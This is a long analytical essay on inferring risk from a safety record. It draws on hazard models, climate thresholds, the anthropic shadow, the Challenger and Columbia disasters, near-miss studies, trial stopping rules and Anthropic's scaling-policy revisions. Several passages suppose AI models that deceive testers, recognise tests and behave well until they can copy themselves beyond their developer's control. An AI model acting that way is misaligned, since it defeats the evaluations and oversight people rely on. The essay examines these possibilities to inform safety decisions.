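In the earlier ladder example, the fatal rung was equally likely to be any one of the next ten, so each safe rung made the next one more likely to be fatal. With a hundred steps instead of ten, the first has a hazard of 1/100. After twenty safe steps, eighty possibilities remain, so the hazard at step 21 is 1/80, or 1.25%.

Perhaps none of the steps is fatal. If the chance that a danger point exists is 50%, the hazard at the first step is half of 1%, or 0.5%. Twenty safe steps were certain if there is no danger point and had an 80% chance if there is one, so their overall probability was

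0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

The part of this that comes from worlds with a danger point is 0.4, so the chance that one exists has fallen to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. If it does exist, it is in one of the remaining eighty steps, and the hazard at step 21 is

0.444 × 1/80 ≈ 0.56%

After twenty safe steps, a danger point is less likely to exist than it seemed at the start, but the next step is riskier than the first one was. Both trends continue with each safe step. After 99 safe steps, the chance that a danger point exists is only about 1%, but all of that chance falls on step 100, which is therefore about twice as dangerous as step 1.

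| Belief at the start | Hazard at step 1 | Hazard at step 21, after twenty safe steps | Chance of disaster somewhere in steps 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unknown hazard at every step, all values equally likely | 50% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Same unknown hazard at every step, probably about 1% | 1% | 0.83% | 14% |
| A danger point somewhere in 100 steps | 1% | 1.25% | 25% |
| An even chance of a danger point somewhere in 100 steps | 0.5% | 0.56% | 11% |

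Survival lowers the risk estimate of Laplace's reasoner far more than anyone else's in the table, yet that reasoner's estimate is still the highest. So a developer who knows that a clean record has lowered the estimate also needs to know where it started.

Both patterns probably occur in AI. The chance that some customer uses a chatbot to commit fraud is roughly the same from one similar release to the next, so a good record on fraud is some evidence about the next release. The risk that a model becomes able to escape its developer's control seems closer to the second pattern, a hidden danger point, because it depends on how capable the model is, not on how many harmless models came before it. A company that uses its record on fraud to argue that the next model won't escape is applying evidence from the first pattern to the second.

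### What a safe step teaches about an unknown threshold

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds a hidden threshold to a standard model of the climate and the economy to work out how a sensible planner should act. At some unknown temperature, the climate changes abruptly and permanently. The planner learns where that temperature is only by warming the planet and seeing whether the change occurs.

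Their 2012 working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, gives the hazard for each period. Every temperature between the highest reached so far, *T*, and an upper bound, *T*ₘₐₓ, is equally likely to be the threshold. If the temperature rises to *T*′, the chance of crossing is

(*T*′ − *T*)/(*T*ₘₐₓ − *T*)

If the temperature doesn't rise, the risk of disaster is zero. With the paper's main upper bound of 4.27°C, warming from 1.0°C to 1.1°C carries a risk of about 3%, and warming from 3.0°C to 3.1°C carries a risk of about 8%. When a step causes no disaster, the planner learns that the temperatures reached so far are safe, and for the same reason the next step of equal size is riskier.

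The possibility of a threshold raises the optimal carbon tax by a proportion that grows over the century, and it lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. In a simplified version of the model, in which temperature responds to emissions immediately, the planner lets the planet warm to the highest temperature known to be safe and then holds it there for most of a century. Slightly more warming would risk crossing the threshold, and slightly less would give up benefits without reducing that risk. The planner stops there by weighing only costs and benefits, without a bright line or precommitment.

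That result undercuts the claim that one more step is always as easy to justify as the last. Somebody has already taken the last step and survived, which doesn't show that the next one is safe. The earlier one-step test can lead to the same conclusion. If the stake starts at 100 and each step adds 2, a developer who believes there is a danger point somewhere in a hundred steps should stop after 25, even without having seen a warning sign.

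The planner stops at the edge only if it can hold the temperature there. In the full model, the climate responds slowly, so temperature keeps rising after emissions start to fall, and holding it constant is no longer the best plan. An AI company has more control in one respect, because it can choose not to train a larger model. But it can't choose exactly how capable its next model will be, and a single training run may take it well past the edge.

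The effect also depends on what the planner believed at the start. When Lemoine and Traeger moved the upper bound as far out as 9°C, the best policy came closer to the policy for a world with no threshold. AI developers who think the danger is remote are in a similar position, since their safe steps so far do little to show whether they are right. The number of dangers matters too. *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) found that including three possible climate thresholds instead of none roughly doubled the best carbon tax for 2015, from $5.70 to $11 per ton. A developer worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control might likewise need more caution than any one of those dangers would justify.

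### When the harm comes late

The reasoning so far applies when a company finds out at once whether its last step was fatal. If disaster comes after a delay, the latest steps may not have been safe even though nothing has happened yet. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to be at any of a hundred steps, and disaster comes five steps after the company reaches it. After twenty steps without harm, the company can be sure only that the first fifteen were safe. The danger point could be at any of the other 85, so there is a 5 in 85 chance, about 6%, that the company has already reached it. If the company then pauses for as long as five steps would take and nothing happens, it can be sure that all twenty were safe.

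Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, use the term *legacy of the past* for the chance that a disaster is already on its way. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. A skater may hear the ice crack before it gives way, but the planner in their model has to go on without knowing whether a disaster has been triggered. History matters, as it does in Guillouet and Martimort's model, because a fast recent advance leaves a larger legacy than a slow one to the same point.

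When the legacy is large, the same evidence can justify either retreating or taking more risk, depending on whether holding back would reduce the damage. If it would, the planner should retreat while the legacy shrinks, and may later return to the old level or go beyond it. Liski and Salanié's example is an early lockdown in a pandemic, followed by a period in which infections rise again. If holding back would barely reduce the damage, a larger legacy is a reason to take more risk, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits while they last.

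For AI, the first case supports a temporary pause after a rapid jump in capability, long enough for hidden problems to appear. The second case is the reasoning of a developer who thinks disaster is probably coming anyway. That developer still has to show that restraint would achieve nothing, because a large legacy doesn't imply it. For example, a model that has learned to deceive its testers does less damage in a laboratory than in a power company.

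### Records that cannot tell safe from dangerous

A clean record is worthless as evidence if a dangerous system would have produced it too. Suppose a dangerous model would behave well until it could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, and no model so far has had that ability. Twenty safe steps were then certain whether the models were dangerous or not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio:

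new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if dangerous ÷ chance of the record if safe)

Here the ratio is 1, so someone who began with a 10% suspicion should still be at 10%, even after a hundred more safe steps without that ability. If a dangerous model instead had a 5% chance of revealing that it was dangerous at each step, twenty safe steps would reduce the suspicion to about 4%. If the chance were only 1%, the same twenty steps would reduce it to about 8%.

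*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives a simple example of such evidence. A woman fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing about small fish, because her net couldn't have caught any. But if somebody who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it, the size of the holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. Her conclusion should depend on everything she knows, including how she got the net.

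If a company's monitoring can detect only obvious misbehaviour, finding none is little evidence that subtle misbehaviour is absent. And if the company chose its monitoring because it was cheap, that choice is no evidence about what misbehaviour exists.

This point alone can't justify a pause. If a hypothesis predicts good behaviour until it is too late, good behaviour is evidence neither for nor against it, so someone who first gave it a probability of 0.1% should stay at 0.1%. Its proponents need other evidence, such as experiments in which researchers give a model an apparent chance to escape. They can fairly say, though, that their opponents can't refute the hypothesis by pointing to the record of good behaviour.

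### Histories that nobody could have seen

Some philosophers have argued that the record is also misleading because nobody could look back on a disaster that killed everyone. People will always find a past without one, however dangerous the world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. They call the histories that nobody could survive to observe the *anthropic shadow*.

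In their main example, as Thomas reports it, a huge volcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. A period therefore has a 50% chance of passing without an eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive and a 45% chance of ending the human race. Among the periods that people survive, the share with an eruption is

0.05/0.55 = 1/11

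Survivors would see an eruption in about one period in eleven, although the true chance is one in two, or 5.5 times as high. If this reasoning is right, a clean record in AI would provide no evidence about the risk of extinction, even with a good understanding of how each step worked.

Thomas accepts the calculation but not the conclusion. Survivors of a very dangerous world would see too few eruptions, but such a world would hardly ever have survivors. The rarity of survivors also has to count as evidence, and it exactly cancels the effect of seeing too few eruptions.

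We can check the cancellation by supposing that people have lived through two eruptions in 22 periods, then comparing a true rate of one eruption in two periods with a true rate of one in eleven.

- Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times more likely at the lower rate.
- Given that people survived, seeing as many as two eruptions is about 15 times more likely at the higher rate.
- Together, the record favours the lower rate by about 79,000/15, or roughly 5,000 to 1.

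Anyone who counted eruptions and ignored the danger to life would get the same 5,000 to 1, as if they had tossed a coin 22 times and seen two heads. The argument for the shadow relies only on the factor of 15.

Thomas argues that it makes no difference who is looking. He imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth's history from a distance and is in no danger from the volcano. Jill could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so when she learns that they survived, she should plainly take it as evidence that eruptions are rare. A human with the same records has the same evidence, except that he knows he is the human and not the Martian, which is irrelevant to how often volcanoes erupt.

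*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same case with an example of two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at himself, pulls the trigger and survives. He has learned that he is probably holding the gun that rarely fires. If he had learned nothing, he should be willing to swap guns for the second round, but players who swap have only about 1 chance in 1,000 of surviving both rounds, while players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance.

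The dispute isn't completely settled. Thomas acknowledges that the analysis relies on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. If eruptions determine how many people ever live, learning which person one is might also be evidence about eruptions, and philosophers disagree about how to handle that. According to the forum post, the anthropic shadow argument still works if there are very many inhabited planets and people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. The post describes the second assumption as arbitrary, and it is hard to see why a decision about AI should depend on it.

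Thomas's reply looks right, but the record for AI is still short. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and Thomas notes that this supports a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year over one of 7 in 100,000 by a factor of about a million. Twenty AI models without a disaster support a hazard of 1% per model over one of 10% by a factor of about seven. Defenders of bright lines can call this weak evidence without appealing to the anthropic shadow. The shadow isn't an issue for disasters that would leave survivors, such as a cyberattack on hospitals.

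Ordinary selection can still distort a record. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. That proves nothing about the diet, because he chose people who were still alive. If he had chosen ten young people at random and they had all reached 100, that would have been good evidence. Similarly, a company that shows a regulator its twenty safest projects has learned nothing from their safety. It needs to count every project it started, including those it abandoned because something went wrong.

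### Evidence that could tell the models apart

Twenty safe steps are consistent with all these accounts of the danger, so people who disagree about the next step need evidence that would be expected under some of the accounts but not others.

Near misses are one source of evidence about the risk of the next step. Suppose that a tenth of serious incidents turn into disasters. If a company has had no serious incidents in twenty steps, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 22 chance of one at the next step, and so about a 0.45% chance of disaster. For a second company that had incidents at four of its twenty steps, the rule gives a 5 in 22 chance of another, and so about a 2.3% chance of disaster. Both companies can report the same number of past disasters, but the second is five times as likely to have one at the next step.

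A cluster of incidents in the later steps is also strong evidence that the danger is growing with capability. If four incidents fell at random among the twenty steps, the chance that all four would come in the last five is about 1 in 1,000. But the company also needs evidence for the figure of one disaster in ten incidents. If it knows only that its four incidents ended harmlessly, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the fifth will end in disaster at 1 in 6, though people often find a harmless outcome more reassuring than that. Counting near misses also won't detect a model that shows no sign of danger until it gains a later ability.

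Capability tests can help there, because they show whether a model has the ability yet. Tests can also measure danger directly. Suppose a test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A dangerous model passes 30% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, so a pass divides the odds of danger by three and lowers a 10% probability of danger to under 4%. Twenty safe steps would lower the odds by about as much if a dangerous model had a 5% chance of causing harm at each step. But if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it passes as often as a safe one, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

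Predictions recorded before a step make all this evidence harder to explain away. Before training a model, a developer could write down the range of scores it expects on a set of hacking tasks and the chance of a serious incident in the first three months. If the model scores within that range, that is some evidence that the developer understands how this step relates to the earlier ones, which makes their safety stronger evidence about this one. If the model scores far above the range, the step was larger than the developer thought, and the earlier safety record may not apply.

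Critics can record their own predictions. If the developer gave a 70% chance of three months without a serious incident and a critic gave 35%, three months without one would favour the developer's view by 2 to 1. Five such releases with the same forecasts would favour it by 32 to 1. If both gave the same probability, the lack of incidents would give neither a reason to change their mind about the next model.

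## How organisations treat hazards that have not yet hurt them

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between them. Before the shuttle flew, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, predicted that hot gas from the burning fuel would not touch the rings. Inspectors soon began finding burnt rings after flights, but NASA kept flying until 28 January 1986, when a joint leaked and destroyed the shuttle *Challenger*, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own safety limits as acceptable because they have not yet caused harm.

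### How damage to the rings became acceptable

Engineers had evidence that the joint was flawed before the first flight, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). In a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint open, although the designers had calculated that it would close more tightly. Once the joint opened, the second ring, a backup, could lose contact with the metal. NASA required such a system to survive the failure of one part. By December 1982, managers had accepted that the joint might not, and they reclassified it as a part whose failure could kill the crew. But they didn't ground the shuttle or redesign the joint. NASA headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch, and many managers kept relying on the second ring.

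Meanwhile, the damage got worse.

| Flight | What inspectors found | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches burnt away from a first ring | Nobody raised it at the next flight's top-level review |
| February 1984 | Charring up to 0.050 inches deep | Analysts put the maximum possible at 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past two first rings in the joints between cases, and heat damage to a second ring | Exposure was brief, and there was a second ring |
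| April 1985 | 0.171 inches gone from a first ring that had never sealed, and 0.032 inches from the second | Managers blamed a weak leak test and strengthened it |

Analysts calculated the 0.090-inch limit on erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings only after the rings had started to burn, and it left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, the damage to one ring was nearly twice that limit. Managers replied that the limit applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one hadn't.

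One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the rings. Higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, letting hot gas through. When NASA raised the pressure at the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it reached 88%. Both Thiokol and NASA knew that the damage was connected to the test pressure.

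After the April 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, placed a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle, then waived it for every flight that followed. The commission saw this as a failure of a rule meant to stop flights. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, argues instead that the people who looked like rule-breakers to outsiders were following NASA's rules. She found that a launch constraint required an extra review, not a halt, and that a waiver was the signed record of that review.

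A 1980 NASA letter quoted by the commission partly supports both sides. It allowed a launch if there was enough reason to conclude that the problem "will not occur" on that flight. So waivers were legitimate, and Mulloy had a reason for one, because the stronger leak test was supposed to guarantee a working first ring. But nozzle rings eroded on four of the next six flights. Mulloy also described a looser standard to the commission: whether the latest damage fell within NASA's "experience base". That standard can't stop a slow decline, because each flight that returns with a damaged ring extends the experience base. A safety rule that compares each AI model with the last one released has the same flaw.

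### Mistake or gamble

Vaughan reviewed more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and found the same sequence flight after flight. Engineers noticed damage and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, decided the joint could tolerate it, and set a numerical standard. When the next flight came back safely, the decision became a precedent. Sometimes several undamaged flights followed a damaged one, which suggested that a repair had worked, or the damage had an unusual cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became routine, it no longer stood out.

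The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had also prepared the charts that justified earlier flights. Money influenced what people worried about, too. A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes, because boosters without parachutes sank and were expensive to replace. By comparison, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings." Objections also got shorter as they moved up through the levels of review. Engineers might argue all day at the lowest level, but the top level received two pages and spent ten minutes on them.

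Her account makes the drift more worrying, because replacing reckless managers wouldn't have prevented it. One weakness is that she started from a disaster. The words "acceptable risk" also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts, and more than 700 parts shared the joint's rating for the consequences of failure. Most of those accepted flaws never destroyed anything. Accepting a flaw is therefore poor evidence of bad judgement, and people inside NASA couldn't easily tell which accepted flaw would be fatal.

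The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, thought they could have known more than they did. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he objected to inferring "a safety factor of three" from the fact that the rings had burnt only a third of the way to the depth at which they failed. If a bridge is meant to carry a load without damage and a beam cracks a third of the way through, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor left, because the crack means that the designers were wrong about it.

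Feynman compared flying on past success to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". A safe flight despite damage would be reassuring if engineers fully understood what controlled the damage, but the damage varied from joint to joint and flight to flight, and nobody could say why. The next burn could therefore be three times as deep. Vaughan objects to the comparison because a roulette player knows that the gun may be loaded, while NASA's staff believed their analysis. This objection fairly defends their honesty but does not answer Feynman's point about the evidence.

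Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers 1 in 300 and NASA's management 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights before the *Challenger* disaster gave little evidence about which estimate was right, since a shuttle with a 1% risk per flight gets through 24 flights about 79% of the time. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

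Feynman's best example of a moving limit comes from the shuttle's engines, which worked perfectly on the day of the Challenger accident. NASA's original rule let a part run for half as long as two test samples had run without failing. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades, the earliest after 1,375 seconds at full power. The rule would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. When people pointed out that the factor of two had gone, others replied that one engine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900, so the new limit was cautious. Finally, officials stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a blade that broke completely, which had never happened. Feynman allowed that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But by then every part of the original rule had changed,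 and no one had announced that it had been abandoned.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). NASA's coldest launch until then, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past the first ring in two of the joints between cases. Thiokol had since tested how well the rubber springs back at different temperatures. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. In a conference call the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

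Testimony collected by the Rogers Commission shows how Thiokol came to withdraw that recommendation. One Marshall official said he was "appalled" by it but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that the engineers were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. He was right that the rule was new. The 53°F figure was just the coldest temperature anyone had tried, and Thiokol couldn't prove that 50°F was dangerous or say how dangerous 26°F would be.

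Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that an older limit qualified the boosters only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy answered that this range referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought that was absurd, because the fuel insulated so well that several hours at 100 below zero would cool it by only a few degrees. NASA was keeping to a limit it had set in advance, but on Mulloy's reading, the limit applied to a temperature that cold weather barely affected.

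Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its recommendation against launching. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol couldn't do. The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the dispute.

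NASA's own records contained better evidence. That night, managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The commission also looked at the undamaged flights. Joints between cases were damaged on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300.

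### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint and reformed its safety reviews, but it lost a second shuttle in much the same way seventeen years after the first. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. The shuttle's design allowed for neither foam strikes nor burnt rings. Government Executive's *Warning Signals* (2004) lists six earlier losses of the same type of foam, starting in 1983. NASA dismissed the third as an "accepted risk" and did not notice the fourth or fifth.

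The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared NASA's experience base to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever-larger departures from the design. After *Challenger*, NASA began labelling unfamiliar problems "out-of-family" so that they would get more attention. As a side effect, foam strikes got a reassuring label, "in-family", and less attention. When a large piece of foam damaged a booster in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than they had given earlier strikes of that type. They set the deadline for dealing with it to fall after the next flight, then postponed it until after *Columbia*'s flight.

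Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that she worked on the board's report and wrote one of its chapters, so the board's agreement with her theory is not independent support for it. The board also recorded evidence that complicates the theory. NASA grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts in the fuel system, even though the managers, the budget and the pressure to launch were the same. It did so because everyone could see how a cracked fuel line would destroy a shuttle, while foam damage and burnt rings seemed to need only repairs.

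The reforms after *Challenger* also failed to create a strong outside check. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that the commission wanted a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety teams at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

### Lucky escapes in the laboratory

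Experimenters can measure how much a lucky escape changes people's next decision by telling only some participants about one. This is harder for investigators of a disaster, who already know how it ended. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. They proposed that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the calculated risk hasn't changed. In one of their experiments, described in the paper's electronic companion, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read about earlier near misses.

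In an experiment the two researchers later described to managers, people in charge of an imaginary Mars rover had to decide whether to drive through a sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. About three quarters of those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of those who hadn't learned this.

Some of that boldness could be sensible, since a rover with a 40% chance of failure in each storm would survive three storms only about 22% of the time. But three safe crossings are modest evidence for such a large change in behaviour, and the participants had been told the probability of failure. NASA's managers had no agreed figure, so a clean record could influence them even more.

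*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on how people interpret near misses with hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks next time. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did not become bolder in this way. The wording of a company's incident report can therefore affect its next decision, even if the facts are the same.

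A similar effect occurs when the danger is merely rare and nobody has had a narrow escape. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by trying it. One choice was between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Of those who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 88% of those who learned from experience. People gave much less weight to the 20% chance of winning nothing when they had to discover it themselves.

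The same happens with losses. In an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev, people chose repeatedly between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses more on average (3.2 points), yet they chose it 60% of the time. In a later experiment, people chose between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. At first they preferred the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they preferred the gamble. The certain loss is like the expense of a safety measure on every flight. People who skip the measure usually see only the saving.

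Psychologists disagree about what causes the gap. Fox and Hadar, who reanalysed the 2004 data, attribute it mainly to small samples. Someone who tries a gamble ten times has about a 35% chance of never meeting an outcome that happens one time in ten, and can't give weight to something they haven't seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than this sampling error explains. On either account, an organisation with twenty flights or twenty AI models behind it has much the same practical problem, because its sample is small. If people also underweight the rare failures in that sample, more experience will only partly help.

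The participants played individually for small stakes, with no engineers to correct them. Their behaviour shows that a safe record can lead people to take more risk than the odds justify, but not that a whole organisation must drift the same way.

### Limits that held

Researchers running clinical trials face a similar temptation and often set a fixed limit to counter it. They want to check the results as they come in, since a clear benefit or harm would be a reason to stop early. But each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If they check five times and accept any result that luck alone would produce at most 5% of the time, a useless treatment will pass at least one check about 14% of the time.

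One solution is the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which statisticians calculate before the trial begins. For five evenly spaced checks, researchers may stop at check *k* only if the difference between the treated and untreated patients, measured in standard errors, is at least

2.04 × √(5/*k*)

That gives a limit of 4.56 at the first check, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 at the last. Early results have to be very strong because they come from few patients, and the chance of wrongly finding an effect over all five checks stays at 5%. The limit falls during the trial on a schedule that nobody can adjust after seeing the results. Usually an independent board looks at the data, and the researchers and the company paying for the trial don't see them.

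In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of hormone therapy, a limit of this kind helped stop the testing of a treatment that many doctors already believed in. In 2000 and 2001, the trial's board saw more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots than expected among the women taking oestrogen and progestin. The balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain, so the trial continued and the women received a warning. In 2002, the number of breast cancers crossed the boundary set in advance, a combined measure also indicated that harms outweighed benefits, and the trial stopped about three years early. The boundary didn't decide this by itself, because boards treat such limits as strong guidance to weigh against other evidence, and the sponsor can usually reject their advice. A single trial also can't show how often boards follow their boundaries.

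Engineers sometimes remove the operator's discretion over a safety limit entirely. Nineteenth-century steamboat crews were known to weigh down the safety valves on their boilers to get more pressure. A modern pressure vessel may have a rupture disc, a thin metal sheet that bursts at a set pressure and releases the contents. The operator on duty can't override it. Someone could still fit a stronger disc beforehand, but that takes a separate decision, usually by someone who isn't trying to finish the current job.

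The disc works because pressure is easy to measure and engineers know how much the vessel can stand. The trial boundary works with much less certainty because researchers can count what happens to patients. A company worried that an AI model might escape its control has neither advantage. It can't wait for several escapes to get reliable data, and its tests measure abilities that may or may not lead to an escape.

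That makes most AI warnings more like the burnt rings than the cracked fuel line. NASA's managers stopped without an outside board when the path to disaster was obvious, so independence matters most when the path is unclear. In those cases, people under pressure to launch could redefine the limits that moved, and they judged new damage against damage they had already accepted. The trial's limit measured total harm from the start, and people who gained nothing from continuing applied it. The night before *Challenger*'s launch also shows that the limit must measure the right thing, and that a limit first set the night before a launch is very hard to defend.

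For AI, the normalisation of deviance is still mostly an analogy. Vaughan could document it at NASA because the joint's designers had stated how it should perform, inspectors had measured its actual performance, and a presidential commission could compel NASA to hand over the records. Zhu's count of weakened safety commitments shows that companies changed their wording, but it doesn't show what their staff had seen in the models by then or how they had explained it to themselves. To test for drift directly, an outsider would need a company's original predictions, its test results and the reasons it gave at each release for going ahead. Without them, the outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had learned that its early fears were exaggerated or had just got used to the danger.

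## How Anthropic's pause commitment changed as its models approached the thresholds

Anthropic's public records are fairly good, so outsiders can compare the pause it promised in 2023 with what it did each time a model came near a threshold. It keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online with a log of the changes, and in 2026 it began publishing why it thinks its models are safe enough to use.

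### The promise of September 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. Anthropic modelled it on biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of acting on its own, would reach ASL-3 and need much stronger protection. Anthropic thought it was too early to describe ASL-4 but promised to do so by the time its models reached ASL-3.

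In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". This if-then commitment was meant to push the whole company to finish its safety work in time.

Anthropic's pause commitment had an exception, which the company widened in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. After the change, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, even if that developer was not a bad actor. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

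### Edits before the first real test

Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, also changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model was near a threshold. The first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. The new one required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that the model was still far enough away. This is stricter because the company bears the burden of proof, but it leaves outsiders without a score they can check.

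At the same time, Anthropic admitted four lapses under the old rules, which it still lists on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests were not designed to give the required sixfold safety buffer. These lapses were small, and few companies volunteer such things. But in both cases Anthropic changed the rule to fit its practice, doubling the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the numerical buffer with an informal estimate.

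Anthropic made two further edits in the spring of 2025, just before it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. On 31 March it dropped its commitment to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one, saying that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Opus 4 was released under ASL-3 with ASL-4 still undefined. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, but the company's own log dates the change to March 2025, less than eight weeks before the release.

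On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from this requirement.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people who might get help with weapons, and that a trick for bypassing the safeguards would spread that help more widely than a theft by one employee. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic could equally have made it a year earlier. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, has since said that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and that covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available. The edit settled that disagreement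 in favour of the version Anthropic could meet.

### The threshold that held

In May 2025 the policy worked roughly as its designers had hoped. Anthropic's tests hadn't shown that Opus 4 could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the company couldn't rule it out and activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic was judging itself, since its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the decision.

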